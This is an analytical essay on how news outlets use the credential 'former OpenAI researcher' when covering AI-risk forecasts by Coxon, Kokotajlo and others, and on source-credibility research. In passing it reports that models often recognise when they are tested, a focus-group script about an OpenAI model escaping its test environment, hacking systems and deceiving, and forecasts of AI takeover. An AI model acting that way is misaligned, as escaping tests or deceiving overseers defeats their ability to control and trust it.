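The Daily Wire, a conservative American news and opinion site, attacked the credential, calling Coxon an "entry-level employee" without highly specialised knowledge or an impressive technical background. It complained that The Wall Street Journal did not mention how new he was to Anthropic until the tenth paragraph, and that other national coverage left this out.

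The complaint about disclosure is partly right. The version of the Journal's story republished by the Greek news outlet To Vima doesn't mention Coxon's move from OpenAI until the sixth paragraph, and dates it only to "earlier this year". It doesn't mention that he spent four months at Anthropic or nearly three years at OpenAI. Huamani doesn't divide up the three years either, and Fortune's headline misled people about them.

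"Entry-level" fits the evidence poorly, because he was experienced in the job even though he was new to one employer. The Daily Wire itself says he had worked at OpenAI for about three years. Pretraining is specialised work, and few people have done it on models as large as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

He doesn't seem to have been senior, though. None of these stories describes him as leading a team or setting company policy. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls him "a low-level Anthropic employee for all of four months". That includes his length of service, which many other stories left out, but omits his years at OpenAI. A reader who saw only this description would underestimate his experience. Fortune's headline, read alone, would make his time at Anthropic seem longer than it was.

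Four months is a short time in which to judge whether Anthropic's managers keep their promises, but it is more than enough to hear what colleagues say about the risk of extinction, especially after nearly three years at a competitor. Those four months were also the most recent, so Coxon's knowledge was much more current than Kokotajlo's had been when *AI 2027* came out.

The Daily Wire infers from Coxon's short stay that he "clearly arrived at Anthropic with the idea of quitting in mind", but offers no direct evidence. Coxon told the Journal that he joined because Anthropic was known for its safety efforts. He said he found those efforts earnest but came to believe that no company could develop such AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he had planned to quit from the start, he could also have waited two more months and kept some shares.

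Coxon is only partly independent. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, but he still holds equity in OpenAI. He has also praised *AI 2027* and said he might next write similar "independent commentary". If Kokotajlo's scenarios influenced Coxon's expectations, Coxon's warning and *AI 2027* are not fully independent forecasts.

People who still worked at Anthropic gave the best answer to the objection about seniority. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and his colleague Samuel Marks also backed it. On 13 September, Anthropic's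 chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

These people had their own access to Anthropic, so they were not simply repeating the thread. Their statements are strong evidence that employees at various levels believe AI could cause human extinction, but weaker evidence that AI actually will, because these people talk to one another and may share mistaken assumptions.

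Hubinger's 10% estimate also covers a longer period, "within the next decade", which runs until about 2036, whereas Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade, around 2030. The estimate therefore shouldn't be cited as a 10% risk by 2030. Hubinger also wrote that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

paddo counts OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who confirmed the thread, quoting his call for "extreme caution". But Pachocki had published those words on the Sunday, two days before Coxon resigned. They show that a much more senior researcher had similar worries, and he can't have been responding to Coxon.

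### Allegations of a coordinated campaign

The Daily Wire also alleges that Anthropic used Coxon's resignation to frighten the public into supporting regulation that would hurt its competitors. This accusation doesn't depend on how long Coxon worked anywhere.

The Daily Wire's main evidence is the timing of reposts and the funding of the groups involved. It quotes Parker Thayer, a researcher who reported that officers of three groups that favour AI regulation, including the head of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, had reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Thayer links all three groups, one of them through an affiliate, to grants from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The Daily Wire also calls Coxon a political operative, based on Brian Chau's claim that Coxon's photograph appeared on the website of Newspeak, a British organisation that the Daily Wire associates with political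 influence campaigns. A photograph alone would not establish what Coxon did there, or that he was acting for anyone in 2026.

Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with a third party. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks Coxon was sincere but suspects that he told safety groups his plans beforehand and asked them to spread the word. Lambert considers this normal "media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and says nobody involved expected the post to spread so far. paddo regards the arrangement with the Journal as an ordinary press embargo and finds the claims about funding less well supported.

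Coxon evidently coordinated with the Journal, since he gave it an interview before he posted. Whether he also coordinated with advocacy groups is disputed; Lambert suspects he did but offers no proof. The accusation does not establish that Anthropic directed him. His proposed temporary ban on improving models would, on its face, have stopped Anthropic as well as its competitors.

### What Coxon saw and what he predicted

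Coxon combined things he had witnessed with judgements and predictions, and his experience doesn't support all of them equally.

| What he said | Kind of statement | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and senior researchers sound calm in the press but express fear privately | First-hand report | Conversations he says he heard, though he names nobody |
| Models often know when people are testing them | First-hand observation | His daily work with the models |
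| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of other people's beliefs | Colleagues confirmed the belief, but Hubinger gave a longer period |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | His view of the race between them |
| Companies under pressure to race will have to cut corners | Forecast | His reasoning about incentives |
| Things could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Forecast | No stated method or probability |

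He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. Readers could easily miss this beside his charge that neither company is acting responsibly. Both statements can be true if he thinks joining the race is itself irresponsible, but a reader who took the thread as an eyewitness account of safety violations at Anthropic would have misunderstood him.

Several journalists noticed how little Coxon had disclosed. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that the thread contains no proof or specific examples. She quotes Ian Krietzberg, a correspondent at Puck News, who says Coxon is "not revealing non-public information". Coxon has acknowledged that he wasn't revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Axios nevertheless called him a "whistleblower" in its headline, a word that usually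 implies exposing wrongdoing.

News outlets differed in how clearly they separated Coxon's report of his colleagues' beliefs from a forecast of his own. Huamani wrote that, according to Coxon, "some" people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. This wording attributes the belief to his colleagues and is more cautious than his own phrase, "the people building AI". In its headline for Forlini's column, Fortune attributed the claim to Coxon himself, as something an "ex-Anthropic researcher claims". Axios concluded that he was one of several people who had seen AI's peak capabilities and were warning that "what they saw could end humanity", but he had warned mainly about systems that did not yet exist.

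The Journal did better by attributing the predictions to him with phrases such as "he fears" and including details that he could have observed, such as colleagues talking about "crunchtime" and an "endgame". But it didn't discuss how his job might support one kind of statement more than the other.

Coxon's job was most relevant to his claim in the thread that "progress is not slowing". Axios notes that the big labs use new models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future models months in advance. A pretraining researcher who had just left could therefore have known whether the next models were still improving at the usual rate. Coxon supported the claim by citing progress that "we have all witnessed" and gave no unpublished results. Huamani quoted the claim without mentioning pretraining, so her readers were unlikely to see why he might know.

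## What happened to the label when forecasts changed or disagreed

Coxon gave his warning once, but Kokotajlo has published a new forecast every few months since 2025. Journalists have kept describing him in much the same words while his predicted dates moved later and then much earlier.

In January 2026 the Irish Examiner carried the Guardian's report that a "leading artificial intelligence expert" had pushed back his timeline. On 12 October, Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026) reported the same delay on the website Auton AI News. A month later, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported a move in the opposite direction. Its headline begins, roughly, "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune".

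The table shows some of the headlines beside Kokotajlo's forecasts. The forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's pages, except for his May 2025 remark to Douthat. AGI here means the project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Date | Kokotajlo's forecast | Milestone | Headline or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Mode 2027, median 2028 | AGI | The Star: "This AI forecast predicts storms ahead" |
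| May 2025 | "more like 2028" | The events of *AI 2027* | The New York Times: "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" |
| November 2025 | "around 2030" | AGI | Note on the scenario's website that 2027 was the modal year |
| January 2026 | Median December 2030 | AGI | Irish Examiner: "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" |
| 2 April 2026 | Median mid-2028 | Automated Coder | The project's own quarterly update |
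| 16 August 2026 | Median November 2027 | Automated Coder | The project's own quarterly update |
| 30 September 2026 | About 50% by the end of 2028 | AI that does the whole AI research process | Voss, 12 October: "Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034" |
| 10 November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 凤凰网: "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune" (translated) |

### Before, during and after the job

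The AI Futures Project has traced Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AGI will arrive back to 2018, so readers can check whether it changed when he joined OpenAI.

In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which the project interprets as a median of about 2070. By November 2020 he saw roughly even odds that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. His median for AGI was 2029 in August 2021, and still was when he joined OpenAI in early 2022. He had brought his date forward by about four decades before he had any inside access.

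By December 2022 his median had dropped to 2027. Something he saw at OpenAI may have taken two years off his forecast, but so may the release of ChatGPT on 30 November, and the record doesn't show which did. His median stayed at 2027 for the rest of his time at OpenAI and for nine months after he left. When he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, he mainly credited a benchmark-based argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing.

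Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland forecasts the same milestone with the same model, but his biography lists no job at OpenAI. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, about four years later than Kokotajlo's. The gap was about 31 years in 2021, before Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, when Lifland's median was about 2060 and Kokotajlo's was 2029. Kokotajlo therefore already had reasons to expect AGI sooner than Lifland did before he worked at OpenAI, and those reasons may be part of why he wanted the job.

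In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the technical post behind the January stories, Kokotajlo mentions "some private info" that pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. He doesn't say where he got it, but he had left OpenAI 20 months earlier, so it more likely came from people he still talked to than from his old job. He kept his median unchanged and planned to revisit the question within about three months. The remark is a clearer reference to inside information than anything in *AI 2027*, and the Guardian's story about a delay didn't mention it.

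### The delay of January 2026

The post, published on 31 December 2025, introduced a new forecasting model. It starts from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, and extends the trend to the point where AI can do all of a company's coding. It then estimates how quickly AI would acquire "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) and how fast progress would be after that.

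With Lifland's estimates, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. One version of the older model had predicted January 2027. The AI Futures Project gives a rough breakdown of the five-year difference.

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development less before it can fully automate coding | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
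| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year later |
| Revised estimates of other quantities | 1 year later |

Part of the first change came from fixing a bug. Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from AI improving more slowly on METR's measure than the forecasters had expected. Most of the delay came from the forecasters correcting their own earlier reasoning, so it was weak evidence that AI itself had slowed down. A reader could reasonably have taken the correction as a reason to trust the forecasters less or the new model more.

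The Guardian's story was more careful than its headline. The Guardian reported that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also explained what AGI means and gave separate dates for autonomous coding (the early 2030s) and superintelligence (2034).

The reporter's comparison was flawed because it used two different kinds of figures. The old figure, 2027, was a mode. The new figures came from the model's default display, which showed what the model predicted when every estimate was set to its median. According to the AI Futures Project, that display used Lifland's estimates, but the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. An explanation at the top left of the website identified the estimates as Lifland's. The project has since made Kokotajlo's estimates the default.

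The Guardian's 2034 figure therefore seems to have come from the estimates of Lifland, whose main credential was his forecasting record. Newspapers printed it beside the name of someone else, a "former employee of OpenAI".

Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by two to three years, from 2028 to December 2030. Someone who read that a date of 2027 had become 2034 would have seen a delay of seven years. That figure compares Kokotajlo's mode for coding with something close to Lifland's median for superintelligence.

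The Guardian could easily have found the correct date. It quoted a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication "and now they are a bit longer still", but it left out the rest of the sentence, in which he gives his usual answer as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The AI Futures Project prints the omitted part and dates the post to November 2025.

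Other outlets blurred the milestones further:

- The business magazine Inc, in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), told its readers that the "former OpenAI employee" had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, that is roughly when a company builds a superhuman coder. Humanity dies in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.
- eWeek described 2027 as a "central estimate", which most readers would take to mean a median or an average. Its writer also moved autonomous AI research to the early 2030s, though the Guardian had given that date for coding.
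- BTW Media gave the early 2030s as the new date for AGI in its summary, and for autonomous research in the text.

The Washington Post's piece, headlined "The world has a few more years", compared the most likely date in the old forecast with new median dates that Kokotajlo had posted himself.

The AI Futures Project emailed the publications about the errors. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any. The project has conceded that it gave its old median forecasts little prominence.

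### The same delay in October

Kokotajlo began moving his dates later almost immediately. On 12 February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, though the project expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it somewhat.

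In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project explained that the length of task AI could handle was now doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had assumed. He had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must handle before it can replace programmers. The forecasters' medians for AGI came forward by about a year and a half, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029.

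*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's median was now November 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. The post also specified that the forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier updates were vague about this, so part of the change since January may come from clarifying that assumption.

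On 30 September, Kokotajlo gave his forecast in person to a US Senate subcommittee. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of AI doing the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He introduced himself by saying, "At OpenAI part of my job was to forecast the future of AI." That sentence is hardly longer than a newspaper's usual description of him, and it identifies the part of his job that was relevant to his testimony.

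Twelve days after the hearing, Voss opened an article by crediting Kokotajlo with helping to set a deadline for AGI, and announced that Kokotajlo had now changed it. The text dates the revision to January, so an attentive reader could tell it was nine months old, but the headline gives no date and uses the present tense. By then Kokotajlo had moved his forecast earlier in two successive updates, and his median for AGI was about five years sooner than the headline's 2034.

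The article was wrong even about January. Voss gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's "median AGI" date in one paragraph and as the date for superintelligence in another. He also attributes the revision partly to practical limits on scaling, though the project had attributed most of it to fixes to its model.

Voss cites September 2026 test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same story as an obsolete forecast about AI models. He also calls the sceptic François Chollet "Google's", although Chollet left Google in 2024.

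A label such as "former OpenAI researcher" is especially prone to this problem because it stays true. An editor who checks it for Kokotajlo will find it correct however old the forecast is. A headline that gave the month of the forecast would have exposed the mistake.

### The shortening of November 2026

The forecast of 10 November depended on inside information that came from METR, not from Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing employees.

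METR used an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests of its models. 凤凰网 reports that the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They estimated that progress in *AI 2027* doesn't reach that speed until around April 2027, five months later.

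In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, and he had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now he and all his co-authors thought it likely in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their methods still gave different dates. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027, while an extrapolation from employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The team published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

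Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic published the curve behind the figure of 1.9, but METR wrote that the public version of its report had to omit most of the evidence that was most useful for judging its main conclusions. Readers of that version therefore have to rely largely on trust in METR's staff, who saw the material, for the 80% estimate. Kokotajlo was in the same position, apart from whatever his contacts could tell him.

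凤凰网 put "former OpenAI researcher" in the headline and left out METR. The article, by the Chinese AI outlet 新智元, is much better than most of the January coverage. It defines the Superhuman AI Researcher, gives Kokotajlo's earlier 50% forecast, reports the confidence interval, and warns that the 80% is a guess. The full article makes clear that the news came from an investigation of Anthropic, but someone who saw only the headline could easily have thought that Kokotajlo had revealed something about OpenAI.

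The unnamed "experts" in Croxton's headline were a vaguer source, but the word didn't suggest that a job at OpenAI was behind the change.

People without the label read the same report and reached slightly different dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He thought many forecasters should have made their latest changes months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace. He may be right, but the companies' statements were harder to rely on before METR had looked at the data.

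### Other people who had worked at OpenAI

For most of the past three years, people who had worked at OpenAI did not agree, even roughly, on when AGI would arrive, so having worked there is not enough to support a date.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left in 2017 and returned for a year in 2023. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He argued that AI agents still couldn't learn continually from experience or use a computer reliably, and that these problems were solvable but hard. The interview's title gives Karpathy's name and forecast but no employer. Newspapers usually call him an OpenAI co-founder, which makes him sound more senior than a "former researcher".

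Karpathy and Kokotajlo left OpenAI within about two months of each other in 2024 and gave these forecasts about a month apart. Karpathy had done technical work on AI for much of his career, while Kokotajlo had worked on governance. Karpathy's answer implies about 2035, the same as Lifland's median that November, and Kokotajlo's was around 2030. Some of the difference may come from definitions, because Karpathy counted all economically valuable work, including physical work, while Kokotajlo's milestone covers only cognitive tasks.

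Paul Christiano led OpenAI's language model alignment team, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and left in 2021. When Patel interviewed him in October 2023, he introduced him as the leading AI safety researcher and named his old team. Christiano put the chance of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, though he said these numbers were some months old. In November 2023, Kokotajlo, then still at OpenAI, had a median estimate of 2027 for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs.

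By November 2026 Christiano had become far more alarmed. Mowshowitz, who mentions him by name without a credential, summarises his new view as very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Forbes Australia quoted him that month as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The two statements are compatible, since a takeover can be possible within a year but a high risk only over three. A headline based on the first would make him sound considerably more certain of an early date than one based on the second.

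Jerry Tworek, a former vice-president of research who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, has a stronger claim to technical expertise and recent access than Kokotajlo. He left in January 2026, and in August he forecast about two years for AI research. If he meant the automation of that research, his forecast was close to that of Kokotajlo, who gave it even odds of happening by the end of 2028.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Kokotajlo at about the same time |
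|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Christiano | 40% by 2040, AI able to build a Dyson sphere | Median 2027, AI able to do 99% of remote jobs |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | About a decade, AGI | Around 2030, AGI |
| August 2026 | Tworek | About two years, AI research | 50% before 2029, Superhuman AI Researcher |
| November 2026 | Christiano | Takeover possible within 6–12 months | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

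In late 2025, Kokotajlo forecast AGI around 2030 and Karpathy around 2035. Both were former OpenAI researchers, so the credential couldn't make either date reasonable. To choose between the dates, a reader would have needed Karpathy's argument about what agents lacked and Kokotajlo's about how fast those gaps were closing.

By the second half of 2026 the forecasts were closer together, but this is little evidence that the credential made a forecast more reliable. Lifland, Patel and others who had never worked at OpenAI also shortened their timelines, many of them after reading METR's report.

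The comparison is limited because these people answered different questions in different years. Building a Dyson sphere would require a much more capable AI than automating research would. Four people are also too few to represent everyone who has left OpenAI, and journalists tend to seek out those with striking views. Access to unpublished results could still have improved their forecasts, even though they disagreed. Two people can draw different conclusions from the same result, and both may still forecast better than someone who never saw it.

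As a group, these four expected advanced AI sooner than most academics. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Perhaps people at OpenAI learned something that academics had missed, but people who already expect AGI soon are also more likely to apply for a job at a company trying to build it. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2029 when he applied.

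## What a credential does to an audience, and what it should do

A reader can't use the label to decide whether to believe Karpathy or Kokotajlo, but it may make them more willing to believe whichever one they read. Psychologists have measured effects like this since the mid-twentieth century, usually by giving people the same text attributed to different sources.

### The same article under two names

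Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had students in a Yale history course read four short articles on topical questions. Each article had a version for and a version against, both using essentially the same facts. Either version could carry the name of a source most of the students trusted or one most didn't.

The students gave their opinions five days before reading, in what they thought was a national survey, then again immediately after reading and four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who were present all three times. The table shows the percentage who moved towards the article's position immediately after reading, minus the percentage who moved away from it.

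| Question | Trusted source | Distrusted source | Net shift, trusted | Net shift, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone build a practicable atomic submarine now? | The physicist Robert Oppenheimer | The Soviet newspaper Pravda | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Is the steel industry to blame for the steel shortage? | A government planning bulletin | A right-wing columnist | 22.9% | −3.8% |
| Should shops sell antihistamines without a prescription? | A medical journal | A mass-market picture magazine | 22.6% | 13.3% |
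| Will television reduce the number of cinemas by 1955? | Fortune | A film-gossip columnist | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| All four | | | 23.0% | 6.6% |

The source mattered most for the submarine question, which was about what a secret technology could already do. Oppenheimer had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, so the students had good reason to think he knew things they didn't. Of the sources in the experiment, he is the closest to an AI insider.

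The question about cinemas was the only dated forecast, and on it the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune. With about 30 students in each group, the difference comes to roughly one student, which is too small to show that the columnist had an advantage. But the experiment also gives no sign that a trusted name made a prediction more persuasive.

Students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, averaging 3.36 and 3.26 correct answers out of 4. They differed in whether they thought the conclusions were justified, and their earlier opinions affected that judgment about as much as the source's name did. Students who already agreed with a trusted source called its conclusion justified 71.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those who already agreed with a distrusted source and 50.0% for those who read a trusted source they hadn't already agreed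 with.

Many Americans already worry about AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, half of respondents thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Some of these people would presumably find a former researcher's warning convincing even if someone else gave it.

Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their net shift had fallen 10.7 points to 12.3%, while the distrusted sources' net shift had risen 7.4 points to 14.0%. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students still remembered much of the content but no longer connected it with the source. About nine in ten could name an article's author immediately after reading, but only about 63% could a month later.

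Psychologists call the rise for distrusted sources the "sleeper effect", and for the next two decades they had trouble reproducing it. Researchers found the fall for trusted sources more reliably, and it matters more for "former OpenAI researcher", a label meant to raise trust. A reader who believed a forecast more in April because of the label may have lost much of that extra belief by May. But Hovland and Weiss thought a reminder of the source might bring its influence back, and news stories about Kokotajlo repeat the label every time he revises his dates.

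The experiment also had no neutral condition, in which students read an article with no source named. Hovland and Weiss attributed the difference mainly to students rejecting the distrusted sources. Only 1% of students considered Pravda trustworthy, compared with 94% for Oppenheimer. When a newspaper describes Kokotajlo, the realistic alternatives to "former OpenAI researcher" are phrases such as "AI forecaster" or "head of a nonprofit", not a label as distrusted as Pravda, so the credential's effect is probably much smaller than 16 points.

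Chanthika Pornpitakpan's 2004 review of five decades of research found that more credible sources are generally more persuasive, but that the effect varies with the message, the audience and when people learn who is speaking.

### "Researcher" suggests expertise, "former" suggests honesty

Psychologists usually divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define expertise as the perceived correlation between a source's reports and what later checks find. They treat trustworthiness as a matter of bias, which is whatever people think pushes the reports away from the truth in a particular direction.

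Suppose a forecaster's dates for new technologies are always two years too early. That forecaster has great expertise and a strong bias, and a reader who knows this can add two years to each date. Another forecaster, whose dates are too early as often as too late, by large and unpredictable amounts, has little expertise and no bias that the reader could correct.

"Researcher" signals expertise, while "former" mostly signals trustworthiness, and more so if the person resigned in protest or risked money. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how persuasive speakers are when they argue against their own interest. People read arguments from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor about how much power courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone that the courts should have less power. When he argued that they should have more, he was about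 as persuasive as the prosecutor.

To study why this happens, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) distinguished reporting bias, when speakers won't say what they know because of who is listening, from knowledge bias, when speakers' backgrounds have given them a one-sided picture. When a speaker took a position that people wouldn't have expected from the speaker's background or audience, they thought the speaker less biased and changed their opinions more.

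A serving executive who predicts AGI has an obvious financial motive. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that the more powerful and dangerous AI sounds, the easier it is to believe that only a handful of firms can be trusted with it, which helps those firms raise money. Kokotajlo seems to be in the opposite position, because he risked his OpenAI equity to stay free to criticise the company.

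That sacrifice is good evidence against reporting bias, at least when he criticises OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence against knowledge bias, because people who leave a company keep the views of AI they formed there or brought with them. The sacrifice also didn't make predicting an early date for AGI a statement against his interest, since OpenAI was predicting rapid progress too. Kokotajlo came closer to speaking against his interest when he moved his dates later, because he was by then famous for *AI 2027* and had little to gain from saying that AGI would probably take longer.

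### Experiments with AI messages

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a favourable text about AI's effect on the environment, an unfavourable one or nothing. Some of the texts came from a scientist and others from a journalist.

On a scale from −100 to 100, the unfavourable text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points when it came from the scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the journalist. The favourable text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The messenger significantly affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and that result could easily be chance.

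The content evidently mattered far more than the name. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so readers of both versions could believe that a scientist backed the claim. In Roose's column, only Kokotajlo and his co-authors backed the forecast.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* is about a different contrast.

In this 2025 experiment, people read a persuasive message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o about a policy, such as geoengineering, on which few of them had strong views. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about authorship. Naming an AI as the author didn't make the messages less persuasive, even though the researchers had picked topics on which a difference should have been easy to find.

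*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the date of a forecast but not who made it. They had 2,440 American adults read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read no forecast at all. Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but the earlier dates generally had no more effect than the later ones. None of the forecasts changed which policies people supported. A UC Merced press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, says the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is not quite what the abstract reports. If readers hardly respond to a difference of 34 years, a newspaper's choice between 2027 and 2030 may matter less to them than it does to forecasters.

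The consultancy Engagious came closer to testing insiders' warnings in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which recorded focus groups' running reactions to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. The new script was much more persuasive.

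A real incident may well be more convincing than a famous name. But Engagious didn't assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. The three men also run AI companies, so conservatives may have distrusted them for a reason that wouldn't apply to someone who had quit.

None of these experiments included a former employee of an AI company, so they don't measure how the label "former OpenAI researcher" affects readers. The view count on Coxon's thread doesn't measure this either, because it doesn't show what people believed before or after reading. Researchers could test the effect directly at fairly low cost. They could give everyone the same forecast, randomly describe its author as a "former OpenAI researcher", a "former OpenAI governance researcher" or an "AI forecaster", and ask for a probability of AGI before reading, after reading and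 a month later.

### Goldman's advice for novices

How much a credential should persuade someone is a separate question. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

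Goldman counts work experience as a kind of appraisal because an institution certifies someone's competence by hiring them. Readers who see the label therefore learn OpenAI's opinion of the person when it hired them, but not any later opinion. This matters for Aschenbrenner because OpenAI later dismissed him, although it didn't question his technical ability in its public statements about the dismissal.

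Goldman also points out that certifiers pass people who accept the methods and facts the certifiers consider fundamental. This is harmless in a field whose fundamentals are well tested. But whether AGI is close is still in dispute, and if OpenAI tends to hire people who already think it is, having worked there is partly a sign of agreeing with OpenAI.

One of his examples applies to inside access. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut, listening to someone nearby describe the passing traffic, and you have some reason to believe the descriptions. Then you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. A reader who learns that a forecaster left OpenAI a year ago makes a similar but milder discovery. The forecaster no longer sees the company's work from the inside, but once did and may still be good at guessing what comes next.

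Novices often can't judge an expert's arguments directly, but Goldman thinks they can notice when one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer in return. Podcast listeners rarely had this chance, because the critics weren't on the show. An expert's interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is a similar reason for caution.

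Goldman suspects that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Readers can likewise now check much of "What 2026 Looks Like" without knowing anything about machine learning. They can't yet check forecasts of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts, however well they know current systems, necessarily lack track records on predicting AGI itself.

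### How far one forecast should move a reader

Bayes' theorem gives a way to put a number on a credential. All the figures that follow are invented.

A reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by a certain date, and then sees that a former OpenAI researcher forecasts it. Suppose people with this background would make the forecast 80% of the time if AGI really is coming by then, and 60% of the time if it isn't. Out of 100 such situations, AGI arrives in 20, and the researcher forecasts it in 16 of those. It fails to arrive in the other 80, and the researcher forecasts it in 48 of those. The reader has therefore seen one of 64 forecasts, of which 16 are right:

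16 / (16 + 48) = 25%

A second reader also starts at 20% but thinks the forecast is four times likelier when it is true, say 80% against 20%. The researcher would then make only 16 false forecasts instead of 48, and belief rises much further:

16 / (16 + 16) = 50%

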